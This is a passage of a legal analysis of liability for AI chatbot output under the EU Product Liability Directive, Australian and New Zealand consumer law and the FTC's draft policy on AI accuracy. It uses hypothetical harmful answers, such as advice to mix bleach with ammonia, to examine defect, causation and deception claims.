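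The development risk defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a company does not qualify for the defence merely because it was unaware of the defect. The defect must also have remained undiscoverable for as long as the product was under the manufacturer's control, so a provider has to keep up with research after launch.

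The provider of a component also has a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to its manufacturer's instructions. For example, if a shop tells its chatbot to answer every question confidently and never refer customers elsewhere, the provider of the underlying model might use this defence. A court can also reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but not because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

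A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### Which chatbots the new rules cover

Member states must apply the PLD from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products that reach the market after that date, but Reed Smith reports that a correction changed this to after 8 December, so the PLD includes products launched on the 9th. The old rules still apply to earlier products.

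That test is harder to apply to a chatbot that launched in 2023 and has changed every few months since than to a ladder. Under the PLD, a substantially modified product is in effect a new product, and recital 40 applies this to software updates and to an AI system's continuous learning. If no specific safety rule defines a substantial modification, the change must both alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and create a new hazard, change the existing one or raise the risk.

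A provider could argue that it always expected to improve its chatbot, so it foresaw even a major new model. The claimant would reply that a model that can browse the web, make purchases and run programs is a different product from one that only wrote text. Until courts settle this, the provider of an older chatbot may be able to keep a dispute under the 1985 rules well after December 2026.

### One injury under both directives

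Suppose a woman in an EU country asks a subscription AI assistant how to get a stain out of her shorts. It tells her to mix bleach with ammonia. She breathes in the gas, spends two nights in hospital and loses a week's pay. The bleach also ruins her €40 shorts. She sues the provider.

Under the 1985 directive, the provider would first argue that an online assistant isn't a product. If that failed, it would compare its assistant to the newspaper in *VI v KRONE-Verlag*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product.

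She would also have to prove a defect without any EU right to see the provider's test results. If the provider had updated the model since its launch, it could argue that the defect arose later. The claim for the shorts would fail in any case, because it is far below €500. She would probably lose, and many lawyers would advise her not to sue under the directive.

Now suppose that the provider launched the assistant after the PLD took effect and that her country has adopted the new rules. The assistant is software, so it is a product, and the provider is its manufacturer. Her saved conversation and hospital records should make her claim plausible enough to justify disclosure. The provider might then have to hand over earlier complaints, details of any filter that should have stopped the answer, and its tests on questions about household chemicals.

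She could argue that advice to make a toxic gas is an obvious malfunction, since asking about stains is a foreseeable use. If the court disagreed, she could use the fallback of showing that a defect was likely. Lung damage is a typical result of breathing that gas, so causation should be fairly easy to prove once she has established the defect. A later update would not give the provider a defence. She could recover her medical costs, her lost pay and even the €40.

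The claim could still fail under recital 13. The provider would argue that she was hurt by information, like the newspaper reader, and that the law should not treat a sentence on a screen more harshly than the same sentence in a book. The recital also refers to software causing damage "through its execution", which fits a robot that hits someone better than a paragraph that someone reads and acts on.

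Her best answer is that she is suing over the software that composed the instructions. The newspaper was paper with an article printed on it, whereas the assistant's function is to produce answers. Recital 32 refers to the legitimate expectation that software and its algorithms will prevent hazardous behaviour, and a missing safety filter is a flaw in the software on any view. Excluding all output would also mean that the PLD rarely applied to standalone chatbots, although its recitals expressly include AI systems. I expect this argument to be stronger where she can point to a failed safeguard than where the assistant made an ordinary factual mistake, but the text does not settle this.

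Even if she wins that point, the court may cut her compensation. Bleach bottles usually carry a warning against mixing, and the provider would say she ignored it. The provider might also raise the development risk defence and claim that nobody could have predicted this particular answer. That defence should fail if the court treats the defect as the assistant's general tendency to produce dangerous instructions, because the whole industry knows about that tendency.

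### Which countries have adopted the directive

Reed Smith reviewed the progress of all 27 member states about four months before the deadline:

| Progress by August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
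| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to the October press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Slovakia and the Netherlands were also on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Austria published a draft and took comments until 12 November, but Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had not put a bill before parliament. Although Northern Ireland is outside the EU, it also has to implement the PLD, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

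Delays in writing the Product Liability Directive (PLD) into national law matter because a person generally can't rely directly on a directive when suing a private company. If her country misses the deadline, she has to sue under its existing law and ask the court to interpret that law in line with the PLD as far as possible.

National laws will also differ, even though the PLD mostly forbids states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, found that nine states, including Germany and the Netherlands, were keeping the development risk defence. Finland's draft omits it, so a provider there could not argue that a defect was undiscoverable. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden also use less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" a claimant must face,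 and the firm doubts whether the PLD allows this.

Denmark's draft would make distributors liable for product damage unless they prove they were not at fault, which could matter to shops that offer somebody else's chatbot. Freeman and colleagues note that this liability can include damage from negligence further up the supply chain.

### The Australian Treasury's reply

The Australian Treasury considered whether Australia needs a presumption of causation like the one in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, a separate measure from the PLD. It found too little evidence for one. Some respondents liked the idea, while others objected to reversing the long-established rule that a person claiming a loss must prove what caused it.

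The Treasury argues that consumers with small complaints don't face a heavy burden now. Someone who wants a repair or refund has to show that the product malfunctioned, but not why. In the Treasury's example, a voice-controlled AI vacuum cleaner fails to turn and damages a piece of furniture. An Australian could get the vacuum repaired without identifying the fault, and might also get compensation for the furniture. The Treasury considers a higher burden appropriate when someone sues for damages, because more money is at stake for everyone.

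This works well for the vacuum cleaner, because anyone can see when it fails, but less well for a chatbot whose bad recommendation looks just like a good one. The easier route also depends on businesses cooperating. In the consumer survey that the Treasury cites, only 23% of people with a problem resolved it directly with the business.

A shortage of court cases would not show that the burden of proof is fair, because people rarely bring claims they can't prove. But the EU has no results yet either, since no court has applied the PLD's presumptions. Copying the PLD might also change less in Australia than in much of Europe, because Australian courts already order parties to disclose documents and decide civil claims on the balance of probabilities.

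The Treasury is more open to changing the time-of-supply defence. Under this defence, an Australian manufacturer is not liable for a safety defect that did not exist when it supplied the goods. The apparent purpose is to protect manufacturers once they lose control of a product, but the maker of a smart fridge can keep updating it for years. If an update makes the fridge dangerous, the maker could rely on the defence even though it caused the problem. The Treasury suggests that Parliament might consider control, a concept already used in other parts of the Australian Consumer Law. A defence based on control would bring Australia closer to the PLD, and it is hard to see a good argument for leaving the defence as it is.

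The Treasury sees no need yet to change the state-of-the-art defence, Australia's version of the development risk defence. Some respondents feared that an AI company could use it by saying it had no way to predict every output. The Treasury answers that the company would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. If people already knew that certain code in a language model was prone to cause safety defects, the company would be very unlikely to succeed.

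That answer holds only if courts look for the defect in the model. If a court treated each dangerous output as a separate defect, the respondents' fear would be justified, because no one can list every output in advance. The Australian defence also depends only on what people could have known when the manufacturer supplied the goods. A provider might therefore escape liability for a danger discovered a month later, even if it could have fixed it with an update. The PLD prevents this by applying the test for as long as the manufacturer controls the product.

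### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to cover fault-based claims. In certain circumstances, courts would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's failure. This could have helped people whom the PLD leaves out, such as someone who loses money because a deployer carelessly kept using a chatbot it knew was unreliable. That person can still sue under national law but has to prove the causal link.

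The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The Treasury's report of October 2025 still described it as under discussion.

Some members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn AI liability proposal back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports on a debate in October 2026 in which the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, saying people would call the charger "cheap, dangerous junk" and expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI safety.

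The PLD already treats an AI system that injures someone much like a phone charger, so the case for another law is strongest for financial loss and other harm the PLD does not cover. The AI Act sets duties for companies but does not give an injured person a right to damages. It can still help that person indirectly, because a breach of a mandatory safety requirement can trigger the PLD's presumption of a defect.

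Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover testing and development. That would go beyond the PLD, which applies only once a company has put a product on the market or into service. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which covers misleading and manipulative selling. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would keep the substance of the existing rules and add nearly twenty obligations for digital business. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions, so the directive still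 applies.

The new act would be a regulation, so it would apply directly in every member state and avoid the wait for 27 national laws that has complicated the start of the PLD. It would mainly cover design tricks, addictive features and unfair selling. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that users would be able to switch off features such as endless scrolling. The act would not replace the PLD's rules on compensation for injury.

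It is unclear how much the Digital Fairness Act would do about generative AI features. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes many of the Act's ideas but leaves open whether it protects consumers well enough when they deal with AI agents. According to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*, an earlier Commission review identified a more basic gap: EU consumers have no general right to reach a human when a business answers them with a chatbot.

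## The view that liability for AI output should stay narrow

Supporters of narrow liability accept that a company must be liable for false claims in its advertisements, but they doubt that it should pay whenever its AI system gives a wrong answer. They are wary of following the EU, whose new directive makes it easier for an injured person to win compensation from an AI company. The FTC, the US consumer regulator, has moved towards the narrow view since 2025, although it has also proposed to police AI companies that deliberately distort their systems' answers.

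Language models give some false answers however carefully a company builds them. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) pointed out in its comments to the FTC that OpenAI tells its users that accuracy "will never reach 100%". It seems unfair to hold a company liable for failing to eliminate false answers when nobody can.

Strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, makes a company pay for the errors that happen but does not require it to prevent every error. A company that knows its error rate can insure against those errors or include their cost in its price. The case for narrow liability therefore depends mainly on what companies would do if they had to pay.

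### How strict liability could deter useful products

Suppose a free AI assistant gives answers worth an average of $1 to its users, and the provider earns two cents in advertising from each answer. One answer in 10,000 is wrong in a way that costs somebody $500, so the expected loss is five cents an answer. The assistant does far more good than harm, but a provider that had to cover every loss would pay out five cents for every two it earned. It would have to charge users, refuse the riskier questions or close the service. Under a fault-based rule, a careful provider would pay no compensation and keep the service open, but the few people who lost $500 would have nobody to claim from.

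The numbers in this example are made up, but they show when the argument works. Strict liability deters a useful product when the provider bears the full cost of its mistakes but collects only a small part of the benefit. That is more likely with a free general-purpose assistant than with a subscription, because a subscription provider can raise its price slightly. The effect also shrinks if most people never claim. If only one in ten people in the example claimed, the provider would pay half a cent per answer and still make money.

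Among businesses that use somebody else's chatbot, strict liability may favour large ones. Suppose the firm in the Australian Treasury's example, which pays $1,000 a month for its chatbot, saves $3,000 a month in staff time. Its net gain is $24,000 a year, enough to compensate 600 customers who each lose $40. But a single wrong answer about a $30,000 kitchen would cost more than the year's gain. A national retailer can spread such losses over millions of conversations, but a small firm can't unless it can buy insurance.

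Still, an Australian firm already runs this risk with its staff, because the no-fault rule also covers what they tell customers. A chatbot increases the risk only if it is wrong more often than staff are, or repeats one mistake to many people.

There is little evidence on the size of the deterrent effect, and neither the Treasury nor ICLE estimates it. ICLE warns that an overbroad approach to deception could lead AI companies to give consumers less information. This is plausible, since a shop could protect itself by having its chatbot refuse to discuss refunds, which would not help the customer with the ripped shorts.

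ICLE adds that competition already punishes unreliable systems, because users can compare chatbots and switch. Its example is Google, which quickly revised its chatbot in 2024 after public criticism of ideologically slanted false output. The criticism worked because the faults were easy to see and made the news. But a customer using a shop's chatbot didn't choose it, and if she wrongly believes that she has no right to a refund, she has no reason to switch because she doesn't know that anything has gone wrong.

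### The Rytr case

Another argument for narrow liability is that the law should not condemn a tool just because some people might misuse it. The FTC has taken both sides of this argument in a single case.

Rytr sells an AI writing service that used to include a tool for writing customer reviews and testimonials. In September 2024 the FTC issued a complaint alleging that the tool produced realistic reviews from very little input. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports that the complaint also alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the tool's "likely only use" was to create fake ones. The FTC accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving others the means to deceive, but not of publishing any reviews itself. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC banned it from offering any service dedicated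 to writing reviews or testimonials.

FTC commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that the same theory would condemn makers of "pencils, paper, printers" or other tools that somebody could use to create a false advertisement. He warned that the FTC risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

Ferguson later became chairman. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the agency set aside the Rytr order, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

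In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners explained that a company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive in at least three situations, and that the complaint against Rytr matched none of them:

- *The company supplies deceptive marketing material to sellers.* Rytr supplied a tool, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had actually used it to create and publish a false review.
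- *The product is inherently deceptive.* The complaint itself acknowledged a legitimate use, which was drafting a review for the customer to edit.
- *The company knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.* The complaint mentioned users who generated huge numbers of reviews, but it never alleged that Rytr knew they were deceiving anyone.

The commissioners said the unfairness claim failed because the complaint did not show that the tool was likely to injure consumers or weigh any such injury against its benefits. They concluded that, because there was no violation, the order protected nobody and burdened a new industry.

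The point about evidence is a good one, because a ban is a severe remedy when the agency has not identified one published fake review. The pencil comparison is weaker, because a pencil does not compose a detailed account of a product its owner may never have used. It is also hard to think of an innocent reason for one subscriber to need tens of thousands of reviews. If the agency had traced some of those reviews to a shopping site and shown that Rytr had noticed, its complaint might have satisfied the commissioners' own third condition.

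The Rytr decision carries limited weight as a precedent. A commissioner who dissented from the original order had become chairman, Rytr agreed to the outcome, and no court examined either order. The case also concerned customers who might misuse a tool against other people. Someone who asks an assistant an ordinary question and gets a false answer has not misused the assistant, so the decision does little to excuse the provider.

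### The FTC's test for deception

The FTC has separate tests for the deceptive practices and the unfair ones that Section 5 bans. Under a policy that the agency adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A business makes a representation, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
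3. It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about a product.

If the shop's chatbot told an American customer something false about her right to return the shorts, the answer would seem to meet all three parts of the test. A reasonable person believes what a shop tells her about its returns, and the answer determines whether she asks for her money back. The test does not require intent to mislead.

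The FTC's earlier AI cases mostly concerned companies' claims about their products. Sayyed (2026), in comments for the think tank TechFreedom, supports such cases and agrees that AI products have no exemption from Section 5. Applying the test used in those cases to how a company designs its model is new.

### The proposed policy on AI accuracy

The FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covers output steering, in which a provider deliberately alters a model's answers to serve some other aim and does not disclose it. President Trump ordered the agency to prepare the statement in December 2025, and on 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to invite public comments on the draft.

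According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC starts with what AI companies tell the public. The agency cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", similar language from OpenAI, and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It interprets such marketing as a promise that each system is meant to produce the best output its maker can achieve within the limits of technology and resources.

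The FTC argues that consumers have come to trust that promise, even on health, money and relationships. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* quotes the agency's main statistic, that users accept AI output without further fact checking "over 90% of the time". The FTC took this figure from a magazine column about Anthropic's research. The agency concludes that people reasonably expect accuracy to come first unless the company tells them otherwise.

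A company that secretly trains its model to put another aim first therefore breaks its promise. The FTC gives the example of a provider that slants answers to factual questions to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". The motive makes no difference, whether the company is acting on its own politics, responding to public pressure or trying to comply with a state law. The same reasoning should cover a shopping assistant that secretly favours brands that pay the provider, although the FTC's announcement concentrates on ideology.

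The FTC distinguishes hallucination from a decision to work against the user's expectations, because a company that promises to try its best does not guarantee accurate output. The agency says that false outputs come from "technological and resource limitations" and are not "in and of themselves" a problem under any law it enforces, including Section 5.

That distinction makes sense for a provider's implied promise about its model. It fits less well when the output is itself a business's statement to its customer. The shop that gave the customer the wrong refund answer has misdescribed her rights, and her complaint does not depend on any promise about the model's effort. The phrase "in and of themselves" may leave the FTC room to act in such a case, but the draft does not make this clear.

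The FTC also groups technological limits with resource limits. No company can fix an error that is beyond current technology, but a "resource" limit can simply mean that the company chose a cheaper model or skipped a round of testing. Customers might reasonably want to know about that choice too.

### Which disclosures the FTC would accept

A provider can put other aims ahead of accuracy if it says so clearly and conspicuously. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and a single notice that later disappeared into the fine print usually wouldn't be either. The further a system departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. According to PPC Land, the FTC relies on older cases in which a true paragraph lower down the page did not make up for a misleading headline.

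The agency gives little guidance on what a good notice looks like or when a company needs one. It accepts that users want a balance of qualities such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, and that some ask for fiction. ACT, a trade group for app developers, objects that "best output" has no single meaning, because a child-appropriate assistant and a creative-writing tool serve different purposes.

Ordinary product decisions show how hard it is to define steering. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentions OpenAI's decision to make a model less flattering after concluding that customers found the flattery unsettling and the model less trustworthy. OpenAI changed the model's answers deliberately, and probably made them more honest. Providers also train their models to refuse help with weapons of mass destruction. Few people would call that deceptive, but the draft does not precisely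 distinguish safety training from steering.

### Status of the draft

The comment period closed on 31 July 2026. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the document as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

Even a final FTC policy statement would not be a binding rule. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The statement would show which cases the FTC might bring, but the agency would still have to prove each one under Section 5.

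### The dispute over state law

The FTC (2026) says Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to "coerce" companies into altering their models' output for ideological reasons. It argues that such a law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a ...", meaning that federal law overrides the state law where the two conflict.

Colorado's original act imposed duties on AI companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The FTC predicts that a company worried about liability for unequal results would make its system less accurate and hide the change from users. Hiding the change would be deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and a state cannot require a company to break federal law.

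Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that the law's duty would have applied only where AI was a substantial factor in an important decision about matters such as a job, a home, a loan or health care. It would clearly not have covered an assistant that answers questions about laundry.

Colorado has also replaced the act. xAI sued to block the original version in April 2026, the US Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court stopped the state from enforcing the act while the challenge continued. The replacement, which the legislature passed in May, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. According to PPC Land, the FTC concedes in a footnote that Colorado "materially revised" the law but says the new version raises many of the same concerns.

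ICLE rejects the pre-emption argument even though it shares the FTC's dislike of a patchwork of state rules. It explains that federal law can override state law by implication in two main ways. The first is when Congress has taken over a whole field, but Congress has let state consumer laws operate alongside the FTC Act for decades. The second is when the two laws conflict, either because nobody can obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

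ICLE knows of no state AI law that prevents a company from also complying with Section 5. The FTC's own disclosure rule supports this point, because a company that can adjust its model for Colorado and avoid deception by telling users can obey both laws. To show a conflict, the FTC would have to identify a state law that forbids that disclosure, and it has not identified one.

The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia made a more basic objection in comments led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026). They argue that only Congress or a court can decide that federal law overrides state law, so the FTC cannot do it by publishing a policy. They also dispute that correcting bias makes a model less accurate. They cite a genetic risk test that is less accurate for non-white patients because of who was in its data, and argue that fixing this bias would improve the test.

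Consumer groups worry that the FTC is discouraging companies from obeying state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) says the agency does this by threatening to investigate companies that comply. A company might give in to that threat long before any court ruled on it.

The FTC's narrow view of hallucination would limit its own cases more than anyone else's. States could still sue over a hallucination under state deceptive-practices laws, and so could customers, who cannot enforce Section 5 themselves.

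### Whether AI companies have promised accuracy

ICLE doubts that the FTC could win many steering cases, because major providers do not promise perfect accuracy or complete neutrality. Anthropic's terms warn of "material inaccuracies", and Google tells people not to rely on Gemini for professional advice. A court might dismiss "truth-seeking" as puffery, a vague boast that no reasonable buyer takes literally. ICLE thinks the FTC should stick to policing concrete advertising claims. It also argues that the constitutional right to free speech protects much chatbot output.

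The warnings answer complaints about hallucination better than complaints about steering, because a user who reads that an assistant may make mistakes does not learn that the company has told it to favour a particular answer. But ICLE is right that the FTC must still find a representation and show that it mattered to consumers. That would be much easier if a provider had advertised "no political bias" than if it had only called its chatbot helpful.

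### Harm from errors nobody intended

Consumer advocates object that a person loses just as much from an accidental error as from a deliberate one. The FTC's 90% figure supports this objection because people who don't check an answer won't catch a hallucination either.

EPIC points to the other half of Section 5, under which a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A company can fail this test without any hidden aim. In its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC said that facial recognition had caused substantial injury to consumers, especially women and Black, Asian and Latino people. The FTC faulted the company for failing to monitor, assess or test the accuracy of the matches.

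EPIC uses the case to argue against discriminatory systems, but the reasoning could extend to a provider that released a chatbot without testing it. It would not cover every hallucination, because many injure nobody and a user can often check an answer that matters. It is much more likely to cover the advice to mix bleach with ammonia, because the injury is serious and the person asking may not know to check. The FTC takes no position in its draft on whether steering could also be unfair, but its sentence about hallucination covers all of Section 5 without applying the unfairness test.

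The state attorneys general raise a further problem with the FTC's position. Hallucination may be a technical limit now, but developers may eventually be able to reduce it through design choices. Once one provider had learned to prevent an error, a rival would find it hard to excuse the same error as unavoidable. A policy based on whether a reasonable safeguard existed would keep up with the technology better than a general exemption.

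### Section 230 and content that a model composes

AI companies in the United States might also seek protection under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 law prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider", so a person defamed in a social media post usually has to sue whoever wrote the post rather than the platform.

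The protection applies only if somebody else supplied the content. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose model composes a new sentence in answer to a question seems to fit that definition, even though the model learned from other people's writing. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much, though not in a ruling, at the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, when he remarked that AI-generated material goes beyond selecting or arranging what others have written.

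The provider has a better argument against liability when its system repeats somebody else's words. If an AI search summary accurately quotes a false claim from a website and links to it, the website supplied the information. If the summary leaves out a "not", or combines two pages into a claim that neither made, the system introduced the error. Many AI answers mix quotation, paraphrase and invention, so a court might have to assess them sentence by sentence.

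## Whether an AI feature is a good, a service or a product

Consumers who want to complain about the quality of an AI feature often have to classify it first. In Australia, goods must be of acceptable quality and match their description. A supplier of services must use due care and skill, finish within a reasonable time, and provide something reasonably fit for any purpose the customer has made known. Manufacturers are liable for safety defects only in goods, so a person injured by an AI service cannot use that part of the law. In the United States, strict liability for injuries applies only if the AI is a "product".

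Whether an AI app is classed as a good or a service can decide a case. Suppose the app misreads dates because of a bug that no careful tester would have found. If the app is a good, it may fall below acceptable quality however careful the company was. If it is a service, the company can reply that it used due care. The customer could still rely on the guarantee of fitness for purpose, which doesn't depend on care, but only if she had told the company what she needed the app for.

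### Software as goods in Australia

In the leading Australian case, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Valve Corporation (No 3)* (2016), the regulator sued the American company behind Steam, an online video game shop, in the Federal Court of Australia. Steam had about 4,000 games and more than two million Australian accounts. Under Valve's terms, its fees were "not refundable in whole or in part". The regulator argued that this misled customers about their guarantee of acceptable quality. Valve replied that the guarantee covers goods, and that it supplied a service.

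Justice Edelman rejected that defence. Valve asked him to look at the substance of the whole transaction, but he held that a court must first ask whether there is a supply of goods, because the statute excludes the supply of goods from its definition of services. Parliament added "computer software" to the definition of goods when the Australian Consumer Law (ACL) began in 2011. Before then, courts treated software on a disc as a good but disagreed about downloads.

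Valve also argued that it only licensed its games, so customers never owned anything. The judge compared a licence to a hire, which the ACL expressly counts as a way of supplying goods. A car hire company can impose conditions and take the car back if the driver breaks them, but it has still supplied a car. He also gave weight to Steam's offline mode, which let customers play a downloaded game without contacting Valve's servers. This showed that they had received software they could use on its own.

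The judge did not accept that everything on Steam was a good. A Valve manager testified that software means instructions or programs that make hardware work, and that the music and images in a game are data, not software. The judge agreed that this data was not a good, although he found it hard to see how anyone could separate it from the program. The guarantee still applied because software was at the core of what Valve supplied.

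Valve lost its appeal, including its challenge to a $3 million penalty (ACCC, *Full Federal Court confirms that Valve misled gamers*). But it did not contest the finding about goods (Johnson Winter Slattery, *Valve appeal dismissed*), so that part of the law rests on one judge's reasoning.

An AI app that runs entirely on the customer's phone is the closest match to a Steam game. The provider might still argue that much of the app is data. A language model consists mainly of weights, which are billions of numbers that a much smaller program uses to choose each word. Like the music in a game, weights are not instructions in the ordinary sense. But a game still works if its music is changed, whereas the weights determine nearly everything the app does. A court that looked for the core of the supply would therefore probably treat the program and weights together as software.

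A cloud chatbot is harder to fit into the Valve reasoning. The model runs on the provider's servers with no offline mode, and the customer never receives a copy. A court would more likely call the chatbot a service. The customer could argue that she hires the software, as a driver hires a car, but the driver receives the car, and the ACL's definition of services expressly includes providing "facilities". Downloading a phone app may not help her, because many apps are software that only sends questions to a cloud model, and the wrong answer came from that model.

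An AI function inside a fridge is probably a good, even if it relies on the cloud. Under the ACL, component parts and accessories are goods. The Australian Treasury thinks a home security device and the online storage for its footage would most likely count together as a good. Different guarantees could therefore apply to the same model in a fridge and in a browser. If the fridge's owner later buys a separate monthly AI plan, that plan may be a service.

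The two labels also exclude each other. According to the Treasury, once a court decides that a transaction as a whole is a supply of goods, the consumer cannot also claim for faulty services in the same supply. The fridge's owner could then claim that its AI was not of acceptable quality, but not that the company ran the AI carelessly.

### Hosted subscriptions in New Zealand

New Zealand's Consumer Guarantees Act (CGA) has counted computer software as goods since a 2003 amendment, which was meant to clarify buyers' rights. On that basis, Pratley treats a subscription to ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot as a good. She also considers a fridge whose AI stops writing shopping lists but which still keeps food cold. The owner is entitled to a remedy, and an owner who bought the fridge for its AI can argue that the failure is substantial and reject the whole appliance.

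The fridge example is convincing. The subscription is less certain, because the amendment does not say whether a person who uses software on somebody else's computer has acquired it. Pratley's reading has some support, since a word processor does the same job on a website as it did on a disc. Customers would otherwise lose the guarantees for goods merely because the company changed how it delivers the software, which would be an odd result for an amendment meant to protect software buyers. However, the subscriber gets only temporary access and keeps nothing when she stops paying. New Zealand courts could also consider the Valve decision, whose emphasis on offline use favours the provider, but they don't have to follow it.

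If the subscription is a good, it has to be durable. Pratley asks how that requirement could apply to something designed to change. One sensible answer is that it covers what the product can do and leaves the company free to change how it works. An assistant that could summarise a 50-page document in March but can't in June has not lasted, even if its June model is newer. A subscriber who just prefers the old model's writing style would have a much weaker claim.

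### The European Union's single test

Under the EU's Digital Content Directive, which has applied since 2022, a court rarely needs to decide whether a chatbot is digital content or a digital service. The directive covers both digital content, such as a downloaded program, and digital services, which let a consumer create, process, store or access data. Both must pass the same test of conformity.

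The test has subjective and objective requirements, and the trader must meet both. The subjective ones come from the contract. The service must match its description and have the functions, quality and compatibility that the parties agreed. It must also suit any particular purpose that the consumer made known before the contract and the trader accepted. For example, if a student asks before signing up whether an assistant can transcribe lectures in Danish and the company says it can, the student can hold the company to that answer.

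The objective requirements protect consumers who did not negotiate terms. The service must be fit for the purposes for which people normally use services of that type. It must also have the qualities and performance that are normal for the type and that a consumer can reasonably expect, including accessibility, continuity and security. The trader's public statements, such as advertisements, count towards those expectations. A trader can depart from these requirements only if the consumer expressly and separately accepts the departure.

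"Normal for the type" is a difficult standard to apply to a new technology. If every assistant invents a few legal citations, a company can say that inventing citations is normal. The consumer can respond by pointing to the reference to reasonable expectations, since people may reasonably expect better than an industry currently provides, especially when companies promise better in their advertising.

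The directive also expressly requires the trader to supply the updates needed to keep the service in conformity, including security updates, and to tell the consumer about them. For a subscription, this duty lasts as long as the contract, and for a one-off purchase, as long as the consumer can reasonably expect. If the trader changes a subscription beyond what conformity requires, it needs a valid reason set out in the contract and cannot charge extra. If the change causes more than a minor loss of access or use, the consumer can usually cancel within 30 days. This comes close to a rule about replacing the model behind a chatbot, which neither Australia nor New Zealand has.

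Physical goods with digital functions fall under a separate Sale of Goods Directive, which has a similar test and its own duty to update. Europe therefore still has a boundary between the two directives, but it matters less which one applies.

| AI feature | Australia | New Zealand | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| App that runs on the phone | Good | Good | Digital content |
| Subscription chatbot in the cloud | Probably a service | Disputed; Pratley treats it as a good | Digital service, with the same test as digital content |
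| AI function sold with a fridge | Probably part of the fridge | Part of the fridge | Usually part of the fridge, under the Sale of Goods Directive |

### Features that cost nothing

The Digital Content Directive also applies when a consumer provides personal data instead of money, unless the trader uses the data only to supply the service or to meet a legal duty. A free assistant whose provider uses customers' conversations to sell advertising is therefore covered, and one whose provider uses them to train new models should be too. The directive still requires a contract, and someone who opens a shop's help chatbot without an account, asks one question and leaves may not have made one.

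Australia has no special rule for data. Under the ACL, a donation does not count as a supply unless the business makes it for promotional purposes. Justice Edelman mentioned promotional gifts as an example of how far the guarantees reach beyond contracts. A free version of a chatbot that advertises the paid version fits the promotional exception well. A company that earns advertising revenue from its free users would also struggle to call the service a donation. The ACL sets no minimum price, as its $100,000 limit is only a maximum.

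New Zealand's position is simpler because the CGA's definition of supplying goods includes gifts, and a person can acquire a service just by accepting it. The guarantees can therefore cover a free AI feature whether it is a good or a service, as long as the company supplies it in trade.

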